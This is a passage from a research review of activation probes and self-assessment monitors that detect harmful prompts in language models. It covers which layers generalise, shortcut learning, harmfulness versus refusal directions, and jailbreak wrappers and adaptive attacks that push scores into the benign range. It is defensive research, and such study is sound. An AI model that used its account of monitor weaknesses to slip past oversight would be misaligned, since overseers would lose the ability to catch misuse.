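| Noise and other corruptions | CIFAR-10C | 2 to 5 |
| | CIFAR-100C | 1 to 3 |
| Different style | ImageNet-Cue-Conflict and Silhouette | 2 |
| | ImageNet-A | 0.9 |
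| | ImageNet-R | 0.3 |

For CelebA, MultiCelebA and Waterbirds, accuracy means accuracy on the group where the network did worst. The largest gains came where the training data contained a strong shortcut or few examples of some group. A network that learns hair colour mostly from blond women, for example, may partly learn to recognise women, which resembles the problem with harmful prompts. Uselis and Oh also found that test images from rare groups lay unusually far from training images of the same group in the penultimate layer, but less so in earlier layers.

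However, they chose the best layer using images with the same kind of shift as the test images, and that layer varied between datasets. On Waterbirds it was the seventh of eight. On all three datasets with rare groups, the layer just before the penultimate layer already did better than the penultimate layer, so part of the benefit comes from avoiding the very end of the network rather than from using the middle. When the classifiers could train on shifted images, intermediate layers gained 1.6 to 16.8 points in convolutional networks but −0.2 to 1.3 points in vision transformers.

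Dyballa and colleagues tested image networks on classes absent from fine-tuning, which is closer to the case of a new kind of harm. The unseen classes were most separable in early layers in one network (ViT), at the final stage in another (Swin), and at intermediate layers in several others. A network's best layer for separating five kinds of flower was usually also its best for separating the work of five calligraphers, which suggests that the architecture largely determines which layer is best. As training continued and accuracy on the seen classes rose, the separability of the unseen classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once.

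For language models, the best-known evidence comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested each layer's hidden states as text embeddings in 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining task, which for most of these models is predicting the next token.

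An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture showed a similar peak in its middle layers, while four other vision transformers improved all the way to the last layer. This suggests that next-token prediction produces the peak, which would make the result relevant to chat models. But the 32 tasks did not test whether a classifier trained on one kind of text works on another.

The general idea probably carries over to harmful prompts. An aligned model's last layer has to determine the first word of the reply, and Mohammad and Bayazıt's harm direction is already visible in the middle layers. The numbers don't carry over, and neither does the choice of layer, since Fomin found no layer that worked best on every held-out dataset of malicious prompts.

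A more basic problem is that none of these studies trained a network to separate classes more widely at an intermediate layer. They show that useful information can often be read from such layers after ordinary training. A separation loss trains the layer for a new task, telling known harmful prompts from known benign ones. The layer could then specialise in that task, just as the last layer specialises in the original one, and lose the generality that was the reason for using it.

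### Whether later layers use the feature

A model can evidently contain a strong harm feature even if it can't refuse harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models, including "abliterated" versions, whose makers had edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. In these versions, the harm direction's AUROC was within 0.003 of its value in the ordinary chat models. Base models also came close, with AUROC varying by at most 0.013 within a model family.

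Strengthening the feature may also miss the direction that later layers respond to. In the four chat models, the harm direction computed from the largest values over all the prompt's tokens was about 73 degrees away from the one computed from the last token, which earlier research had linked to refusal. If training moved a hidden state by 1 along the first direction, the state would move by only about 0.3 along the second. Both directions separated harmful from benign prompts well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91 even when Llorente-Saguer applied each to the other's hidden states. We therefore can't tell from a good probe score which direction a separation loss should strengthen.

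### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test could combine eight harm categories, such as fraud, weapons and stalking, with four formats, such as a question, a command, a story and a dialogue. Each harmful prompt would have a benign partner in the same format and nearly the same words, so that phrasing could not predict the label.

Researchers would train for separation on five categories in two formats, use a sixth category to choose the settings, and keep the remaining two for the final test. The test prompts would include training categories in new formats, new categories in training formats, and new categories in new formats. Repeating the experiment with different categories left out, as Fomin did with datasets, would show whether the result depends on which ones are chosen.

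Several copies of one model would receive the same prompts and the same amount of training, but each would have the separation loss applied at a different layer, either early, middle, late or last. Two more copies would serve as controls. One would train only on written refusals and compliant answers. The other would learn to separate two harmless topics, such as cooking and travel, to test the effect of pushing hidden states apart by itself.

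For the original model and each copy, the researchers would fit a probe at each layer using only the training prompts. They would set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar benign prompts, then measure detection and false alarm rates on the new prompts. They would also count how often the model refused the harmful prompts and their benign partners. With 500 harmful prompts in a test group, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so detecting small differences between layers would require larger groups.

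If the argument is right, training at an intermediate layer should improve detection on new categories and formats more than training at the last layer. The model should also refuse more of the new harmful prompts without refusing more of the benign prompts paired with them. If separation improved only on familiar categories and formats, the training would probably have strengthened a shortcut or a feature specific to those harms. If detection improved but refusals didn't increase, that would suggest that later layers don't use the feature. If training at every layer helped equally, there would be no reason to prefer intermediate ones.

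## What tests on unfamiliar prompts show

In most tests on unfamiliar prompts, researchers leave the model unchanged, fit a probe on one collection of prompts, and check whether it works on another. The results range from probes that miss nearly every harmful prompt to detectors good enough for Google to deploy. Much of this variation seems to come from the prompts used to train the probes, and less from the probes themselves.

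### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang and colleagues report the most discouraging results. They trained SVM probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one benign.

They then trained probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval, a small evaluation set from the BeaverTails project, or ForbiddenQuestions, a set of questions that chatbots are supposed to refuse. They tested the probes on three other datasets. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged in three of the models. A perfect probe would flag every prompt except those from Dolly.

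| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

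These figures depend on the SVM's default threshold, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts. A low detection rate could therefore mean only that all the scores had shifted, as in the earlier example where AUROC stayed at 0.998 while detection collapsed. Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the Dolly column allows a rough check. If harmful prompts still ranked well above benign ones, a probe should flag a larger share of them than of Dolly's prompts, whatever its threshold.

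The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval still tended to score harmful prompts above benign ones. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC against Dolly would be about 0.65 for HarmBench and 0.73 for AdvBench, which is poor but better than guessing. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. Those probes had lost the ranking as well, so a new threshold is unlikely to make them good detectors.

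The form of the prompts may explain why the probes did so badly. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mainly of questions, and Alpaca mainly of instructions. A probe could do very well in training by labeling questions harmful and instructions benign, but it would then label most of AdvBench's harmful prompts benign, because they are instructions. This explanation remains a guess, because Wang and colleagues didn't train on their two sets of benign questions, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, in this test. It would fit Llorente-Saguer's much better result with AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist of instructions.

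### Phrasing and alarming words

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in harmful and benign prompts. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%, so scoring well there doesn't require a language model. The probes may have used the same cues, but a probe that detected harmfulness would also have scored well.

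In a second, more informative experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, "cleaned" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe should classify the cleaned prompts as benign. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly classified 99.5% of familiar prompts but only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful.

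GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The Llama probe now passed 96.0% of the reworded AdvBench prompts. In the other models and on HarmBench, the probes passed between 82.7% and 100%.

These results are hard to explain unless the probes relied on a shortcut. Harmless prompts with the structure of AdvBench prompts usually triggered the probes, and changing the structure usually removed the effect. But the probes may still have captured some information about harm, since the cleaned prompts could have scored well below the harmful originals and still exceeded the threshold. Some of the cleaned prompts may also have been close to nonsense, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding words, such as "book" for "bomb". And since an OpenAI model also generated Alpaca, the paraphrases may have passed as benign because they resembled Alpaca prompts,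 which would be a slightly different shortcut.

An obvious companion test would reword the harmful prompts without changing their meaning. If the probes depend on phrasing, they should miss many of the reworded prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The probes also reacted to alarming words. On the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process, they raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. Tsatsos's probes, which trained on XSTest itself, separated its safe and unsafe prompts fairly well even when the alarming words were missing from their training data. So hidden states contain information that helps separate these prompts, although this result comes from different models. Training on BeaverTailsEval or on AdvBench with Alpaca does little to make a probe use that information.

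A more flexible probe did not solve the problem. In Gemma-3-4B, the SVM, logistic regression and a small neural network with 100 hidden neurons all reached 99.0% accuracy on familiar data, but they passed only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts.

### Middle layers and base models in the same test

Wang and colleagues repeated one of their tests at three depths and on base models. They trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca and measured the share of AdvBench prompts that each probe detected:

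| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Last layer, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |

The middle layer scored 4.2 points higher than the last layer in Gemma and 2.6 points higher in Qwen, but 10 points lower in Llama. AdvBench has about 500 prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the two small gains could be due to chance. Even the best middle layer missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

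This counts against a general advantage for intermediate layers, but it is not a good test of one. If a probe can succeed on the training data by distinguishing questions from instructions, it can do so at every layer, including the first, where the probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. Even if an intermediate layer held a more general harm feature, such a probe could succeed without using it.

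Wang and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as slightly better than base models on unfamiliar prompts, but in their figures the base model is ahead in two of three cases. Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who trained their probes on the more varied WildGuardMix, found that performance on new collections of prompts dropped more for base models than for aligned ones. Alignment may well help a probe generalise, but only if the probe's training prompts lead it to use what alignment changed.

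### Two harmless datasets that look further apart than harm

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar problem. It studied seven safeguards that could be stacked around a model, including two linear probes on the hidden states of Vicuna-7B. The probe at an early layer had an AUROC of only 0.643 when separating harmful from benign prompts, but 0.866 when separating two harmless sets of text.

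A probe for harmfulness should score two harmless sets about the same, with an AUROC near 0.5. The early-layer probe responded more to the source of a text than to whether it was harmful. The probe at a middle layer did much better on harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.93, so the early layer may have been too early for this task. Mohammad and Bayazıt's cosines are consistent with this, since they barely rise before about layer 8 in Llama.

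Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block 1% of 805 general instructions that they had not used to train the probes. A threshold chosen this way blocked 26% of the benign prompts in another dataset.

Despite its good AUROC, the middle-layer probe was not robust to attack. An automated jailbreak search that took the probe into account moved the scores of harmful prompts into the benign range, and the probe blocked none of them.

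### High-stakes conversations

Probes have done much better at a related task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. Such conversations can be entirely benign, so detecting them is different from detecting harmful prompts, but the problem of generalising to new data is much the same.

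GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that when they asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They therefore had it invent varied situations first and then write messages for each, in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and they discarded those with ratings from 4 to 7 or low confidence. They then used a classifier that only counts words to remove messages whose stakes were easy to predict from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

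The six outside datasets used to test the probes included medical notes, conversations about mental health, dialogues in which a model uses software tools, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' test, half of the examples in each dataset were high-stakes and half were low-stakes, so recognising that a text was a medical note did not reveal its label.

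The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a layer McKenzie and colleagues chose by cross-validation. The workshop version of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on outside data. Probes that combined all the tokens did best, while those that used only the last token did consistently badly. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern in a smaller Llama model, though with lower scores.

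At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model it was compared with detected 55%. A rate this low is compatible with an AUROC of 0.91, which would correspond to 33% if the scores for high-stakes and other cases followed bell curves of equal width. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm affects a user directly. A probe can still serve as a first filter. It uses about a millionth as much compute as a language model, and sending the probe's most uncertain cases to a language model gave better results than using either alone.

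Adding 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting to the synthetic data also clearly improved the probe. With enough of them, it outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was prompted to classify the conversations. A few labelled examples can therefore close part of the gap on unfamiliar data, though there may be none for a new kind of harm.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test sets, and the same procedure removed ambiguous cases from both. If GPT-4o overrates the stakes of certain topics, a probe that learned the same bias would score higher because of it. McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found them highly consistent with their own. But removing the ambiguous cases makes the test easier than real use.

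A small follow-up makes it less likely that the probes rely on vocabulary. In a course project, Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and ran the probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma-3-12B. It would have fallen much further if the probes depended on English trigger words. The translated texts keep their topics, so the probes could still be relying on topic.

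### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests under conditions closer to real use. Every test set differed from the training and validation data in some way. The benign sets included questions that look like attacks, such as how attackers breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. The harmful sets included conversations that become malicious over several turns, and requests placed before, after or between entire code repositories. Benign prompts in the same long format averaged over 900,000 tokens.

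The simpler probes, trained on short prompts, missed most long attacks. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones.

The attention probe fails because its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt are harmful and each gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get 97% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they get 3%, so the surrounding code almost entirely determines the score.

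Taking the highest score over all tokens avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. When Kramár and colleagues trained and tested this probe with maxima, it missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts. A variant with more attention heads (sets of learned weights) flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

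The design they chose for further work combines the two ideas. It moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest of these averages:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. A long prompt no longer dilutes a harmful passage, and a single odd token counts for less because it is averaged with its neighbours. This probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when its training data included long prompts, but training it that way took 22 times as much compute.

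AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also searched through about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. Its best designs also used maxima over tokens, although nobody had told it to use them, and did about as well as the window design.

The window probe also missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded to hide their intent. It flagged 6.7% of the benign security questions. No design was best on every test set, and Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

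### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in almost everything that could affect how well a probe generalises:

| | Wang and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe should detect | Harmful requests of any kind | High-stakes conversations | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Training data | One harmful and one benign dataset | Synthetic examples of both kinds, filtered for telltale words | Several datasets, including benign security questions |
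| Tokens the probe uses | Last | All | All |
| Test data | Harmful and benign prompts from separate datasets | Both kinds in every dataset | Separate sets, some of them similar in topic |
| Result | Misses 53% to 100% of harmful prompts | AUROC above 0.91, 43% detection at 1% false positives | Misses 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on the type |

The classifier is probably not the main reason for the failures on unfamiliar prompts, because Wang and colleagues tried three kinds with similar results. The layer isn't either, since middle layers failed in the same way as last ones. Using the last token could be part of the reason, given how badly it did in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison.

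The training data are the most likely explanation. A probe trained on harmful prompts from one dataset and benign prompts from another can succeed by telling the datasets apart. This no longer works if both kinds of prompt come from the same source, or if the benign prompts include questions on the same subject as the harmful ones. Training on several datasets at once also helps. Sim and Park and Fomin both did this and reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on datasets left out of training. These results aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' detection rates, but they make it unlikely that probes learn only the style of their training data.

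Design mattered more in Kramár and colleagues' work because they studied a change in prompt length. Averaging over 900,000 tokens would dilute a harmful request, whichever short prompts were used for training. They found they needed both a suitable design and varied training data.

But neither of the more successful studies tested its probes on a kind of harm left out of training. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested on cyberattacks, and McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic situations covered a wide range of subjects. Their probes worked on new formats, sources and lengths, but these results don't show whether a probe trained on fraud and weapons would detect stalking.

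### Asking the model instead

Wang and colleagues also asked three of their models whether prompts were harmful, without giving them any training examples. The models classified 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench prompts correctly, while the probes trained on BeaverTailsEval had detected about 30% in the same models. On AdvBench, Alpaca and Dolly, the models were at least 99.2% accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmfulness but the probes fail to use this ability.

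That seems right, although the comparison favors the models because it covers only the easy contrast between openly harmful prompts and routine ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how the models did on the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the probes had raised many false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' harder tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt flagged 14.1% of benign security questions, twice the window probe's rate, and missed 20.7% of the reworded attacks, half the probe's rate. Gemini's weighted error was slightly lower overall (2.04% compared with 2.64%), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

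*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes self-assessment, Anthropic's cheaper way of asking a model whether a request is harmful. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another language model, so the two could share mistakes. It also covers whole conversations, including Claude's replies, which usually make a harmful request easier to recognise.

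The method takes little compute because the added instruction reuses the keys and values Claude has already stored for the conversation, which are the vectors its attention steps computed from the hidden states. An instruction at the end cannot change the hidden states of the conversation before it, so Claude has to base its assessment on what its layers computed while it was answering. The information it needed was already present in many layers and at many positions, in a form the rest of the network could use. A linear probe reads one layer and has to learn what counts as harmful from its training prompts, whereas Claude learned most of that in earlier training.

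According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments, first on examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from this training. Detection of the omitted kind of harm hardly fell, and for fraud it remained at 80% to over 90%.

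This is closer to an unfamiliar harm than anything in the probe studies above, but Claude had certainly read about fraud elsewhere in its training and lacked only the labelled assessments. The model's ability also seems to matter a great deal. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models detected about 16% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the largest detected 96%. A small open model might therefore gain much less from assessing itself. Self-assessment was also a weak live filter. Attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again, and their success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic uses self-assessment to monitor conversations afterwards.

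### A better test for probes

These studies suggest testing a probe on unfamiliar prompts by leaving whole datasets out of training, rather than random prompts, and repeating the test with each dataset left out in turn. Researchers should choose the layer, tokens and threshold before looking at the left-out dataset. To test a probe on a new kind of harm, they also have to remove that kind from every training dataset. Otherwise the probe may be tested on fraud in a new dataset after training on fraud in five others.

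Each test dataset should contain harmful and benign prompts in the same form. Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts are a good start, if people check that they make sense. Harmful requests in the plain style of the benign training prompts are just as useful. A probe that relies on phrasing would flag the cleaned prompts and pass the plainly worded harmful ones. Borderline prompts such as those in XSTest expose a probe that relies on alarming words. Two unrelated benign datasets add a simple control, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's result shows. If the probe separates them nearly as well as it separates harmful from benign prompts, its main score is little evidence that it detects harm.

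For every dataset they leave out, researchers should report:

- The AUROC.
- The detection and false-positive rates at the threshold chosen on the training or validation data.
- The detection rate after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the new benign prompts.

Suppose a probe detects 30% of new harmful prompts at the old threshold. If resetting the threshold raises this to 90%, the probe still ranks most harmful prompts above benign ones, and some benign examples from the new source are enough to fix the detector. If detection stays near 30%, the probe needs different training data or a different design. Wang and colleagues' figures only partly distinguish these two cases, and the comparison with Dolly provides limited help.

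The benign sets also have to be large enough to measure a low false-positive rate. With 100 benign prompts, as in JailbreakBench, a single misclassified prompt gives a rate of 1%. With 1,000, the margin of error on a 1% rate is still about 0.6 percentage points. The comparison should also include a text-only baseline tested with the same datasets left out.

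## When separation and refusal come apart

To refuse a harmful prompt, a model must recognise the harm and then decline, and it can fail at one step but not the other. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) divides declining into two parts, opening the reply with words such as "I cannot" and maintaining that refusal to the end.

### Two directions at two tokens

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computed a direction in chat models by subtracting the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the hidden states at every layer and token largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. The direction evidently controls refusal, but it may not represent harmfulness. Chat models refuse nearly all of these harmful instructions and answer the harmless ones, so the difference in means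 could come from either harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by reading the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. The model can use the full instruction at both positions, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen between them.

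They then looked at the model's mistakes on plain instructions without jailbreaks, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the instruction's last token, the hidden states for these mistakes tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful. At the prompt's last token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

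Zhao and colleagues point out that the grouping alone doesn't settle the matter. The prompt's last token may also represent harmfulness, and the model may accept some harmful instructions because it misjudges them there. Measuring only refusals after steering doesn't settle it either, since adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

They therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Now the reply that resembles a refusal means that the instruction is harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two instructions:

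| Change to the hidden states | Making a cake | Making a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction added | Certainly | – |
| Harmfulness direction subtracted | – | No |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that merely promoted refusal words would not have done this, so the result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The refusal direction produces "No" even for the bomb, where "No" means harmless, so it seems to promote negative replies whatever the question. It is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the judgement unchanged, because the answer about the cake was already "No" and a push towards "No" could hide a change.

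The similarity between the directions also varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that they were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. A cosine similarity measured at one layer therefore can't describe the whole network.

### Probes trained on prompts the model refuses

Most of the probes described so far read the prompt's last token, where hidden states group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The harmful prompts used to train these probes usually come from collections such as AdvBench, which aligned models refuse, and the benign ones from collections such as Alpaca, which they answer. On these prompts, "harmful" and "about to be refused" are nearly the same label, so a probe can learn either.

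A probe that learned to detect refusal instead of harmfulness would still score very well on held-out prompts if the model refuses all the harmful ones and answers all the benign ones. On other prompts, it would miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, the ones a monitor most needs to catch, and flag benign requests that the model is about to refuse.

The last token can't encode only refusal, though, because Zhou and colleagues' probes also worked there on base models, which have no refusal training. This suggests that a probe at the last token can use harmfulness, refusal or both, and that training it on refused prompts doesn't favor harmfulness over refusal.

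Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that compares a prompt's hidden state with those of harmful and harmless prompts. On persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors were closer on other kinds of prompt.

### Successful jailbreaks that look less harmful

Latent Guard depends on the harm signal surviving a jailbreak. Luo, Deng and colleagues, in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that the signal often weakens. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench and presented each one plainly and inside one of five jailbreak templates. The benign requests received the same templates, so a score couldn't separate harmful from benign requests just by detecting the template. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged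 whether the answers to the harmful requests were harmful.

Their main score for harmful intent is based on attention, not hidden states. They inserted three trained vectors at a fixed position near the start of the prompt and measured the last token's attention to them. A classifier trained on BeaverTails computed the score from these measurements. Plain and wrapped prompts are comparable because a wrapper can't move the vectors. The model generated its answers without the vectors.

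Wrapping made harmful requests more likely to succeed and harder to detect. The share that received harmful answers rose from 5% to 27%, while the AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 wrapped requests that succeeded with the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220, so a randomly chosen successful jailbreak had only a 22% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failed one.

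The score caught a smaller share of successful jailbreaks than of failed ones, which is a bad property for a filter. With a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed jailbreaks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, missing 23 of 27. That is still about 2.6 times as many successful jailbreaks as random blocking would stop at the same false alarm rate.

The same result supports a link between recognition and refusal. The AUROC would be about 0.5 if the two were unrelated, and zero if the model refused every request scoring above some threshold and answered the rest. We would expect a value like 0.220 if the model refuses most of what it recognises and jailbreaks succeed largely by weakening recognition. The relationship could also arise because milder requests score lower and are easier to get answered, but it persisted after Luo and colleagues controlled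 for the plain request's score and outcome and for the type of wrapper.

They repeated the analysis with several other internal measurements, each with its own classifier trained on BeaverTails, and with Llama Guard:

| Measurement on wrapped prompts | AUROC for harmful intent | AUROC for success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to trained vectors | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to rare tokens | 0.760 | 0.195 |
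| Attention without any insertion | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Scores of refusal words at each layer | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard, a separate model | 0.840 | 0.507 |

The refusal-word measurement comes closest to a probe on hidden states, because it converts each layer's hidden state into word scores. It gave a similar result, so the reversal is less likely to be peculiar to attention. The results for other models are harder to interpret. In Qwen the reversal was stronger, with an AUROC of 0.078, but only ten jailbreaks succeeded. In Mistral the AUROC was 0.470, close to chance, and wrapping made little difference because the model already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests.

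The original features still contain considerable information about which jailbreaks will succeed. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on outcomes rather than harmful intent, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on held-out requests, compared with about 0.77 for a baseline that used only each wrapper's success rate. The classifier scored 0.875 on a wrapper absent from training, but only 0.725 on the more varied prompts of WildJailbreak, where a classifier that used only words scored 0.651.

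These figures depend on 27 successes and an automated judge. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, labeled only 14 of them harmful. With its labels, the score for harmful intent still had an AUROC of 0.220 for success, while the outcome classifier's fell to 0.883. It was then no longer clear whether that classifier used any information about individual requests beyond how well each wrapper worked.

### Thresholds fail before rankings

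Luo and colleagues also tested how well the score detects harmful intent when the prompts change. On familiar prompts, AUROC was 0.985 and F1 at the default threshold was 0.925. On WildJailbreak, AUROC fell to 0.850 and F1 to 0.559. These falls can't be compared directly because the two measures have different scales. However, changing only the threshold, using some labelled WildJailbreak prompts, raised F1 to 0.664, so part of the fall in F1 came from the default threshold.

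The scores were also poorly calibrated on WildJailbreak. If scores are calibrated, about 80% of prompts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. The average gap between the predicted probability and the true share was 4.5 percentage points on familiar prompts and 36.6 on WildJailbreak. Some of this increase came from a difference in the proportion of harmful prompts. When Luo and colleagues weighted harmful and benign prompts equally in every dataset, a threshold chosen on familiar prompts achieved an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

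A threshold chosen from familiar benign prompts alone detected 3% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 25% for the best threshold at the intended false-positive rate. No threshold helps if a change to the prompts is drastic enough. Encoding only the harmful prompts left AUROC at 0.85 to 0.89, but encoding the benign prompts as well reduced it to about 0.5, so the score had been distinguishing encoded prompts from unencoded ones.

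### Harm signals that fade before the output

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, use the term recognition–enforcement gap for cases where a model represents harm internally but does not act on it. They trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at each layer of seven Llama and Qwen models. Their training set had 1,000 prompts with sexual content and 1,000 similarly structured descriptions of home scenes. Accuracy reached 99%.

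In Qwen3-4B, the probes worked well even at the first layer, probably because sexual content and home scenes use different words. On a broader collection of tweets and harmful instructions, a detector that combined several layers of Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.855 from asking the model. So the near-perfect accuracy doesn't establish that the layers hold a general harm signal.

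Liu and colleagues altered harmful prompts to get past refusal and compared their hidden states with those of the original, refused prompts. For one type of alteration in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity was about 0.7 to 0.8 in early layers and stayed fairly steady through the middle layers. It dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28, which they interpret as a late override of refusal.

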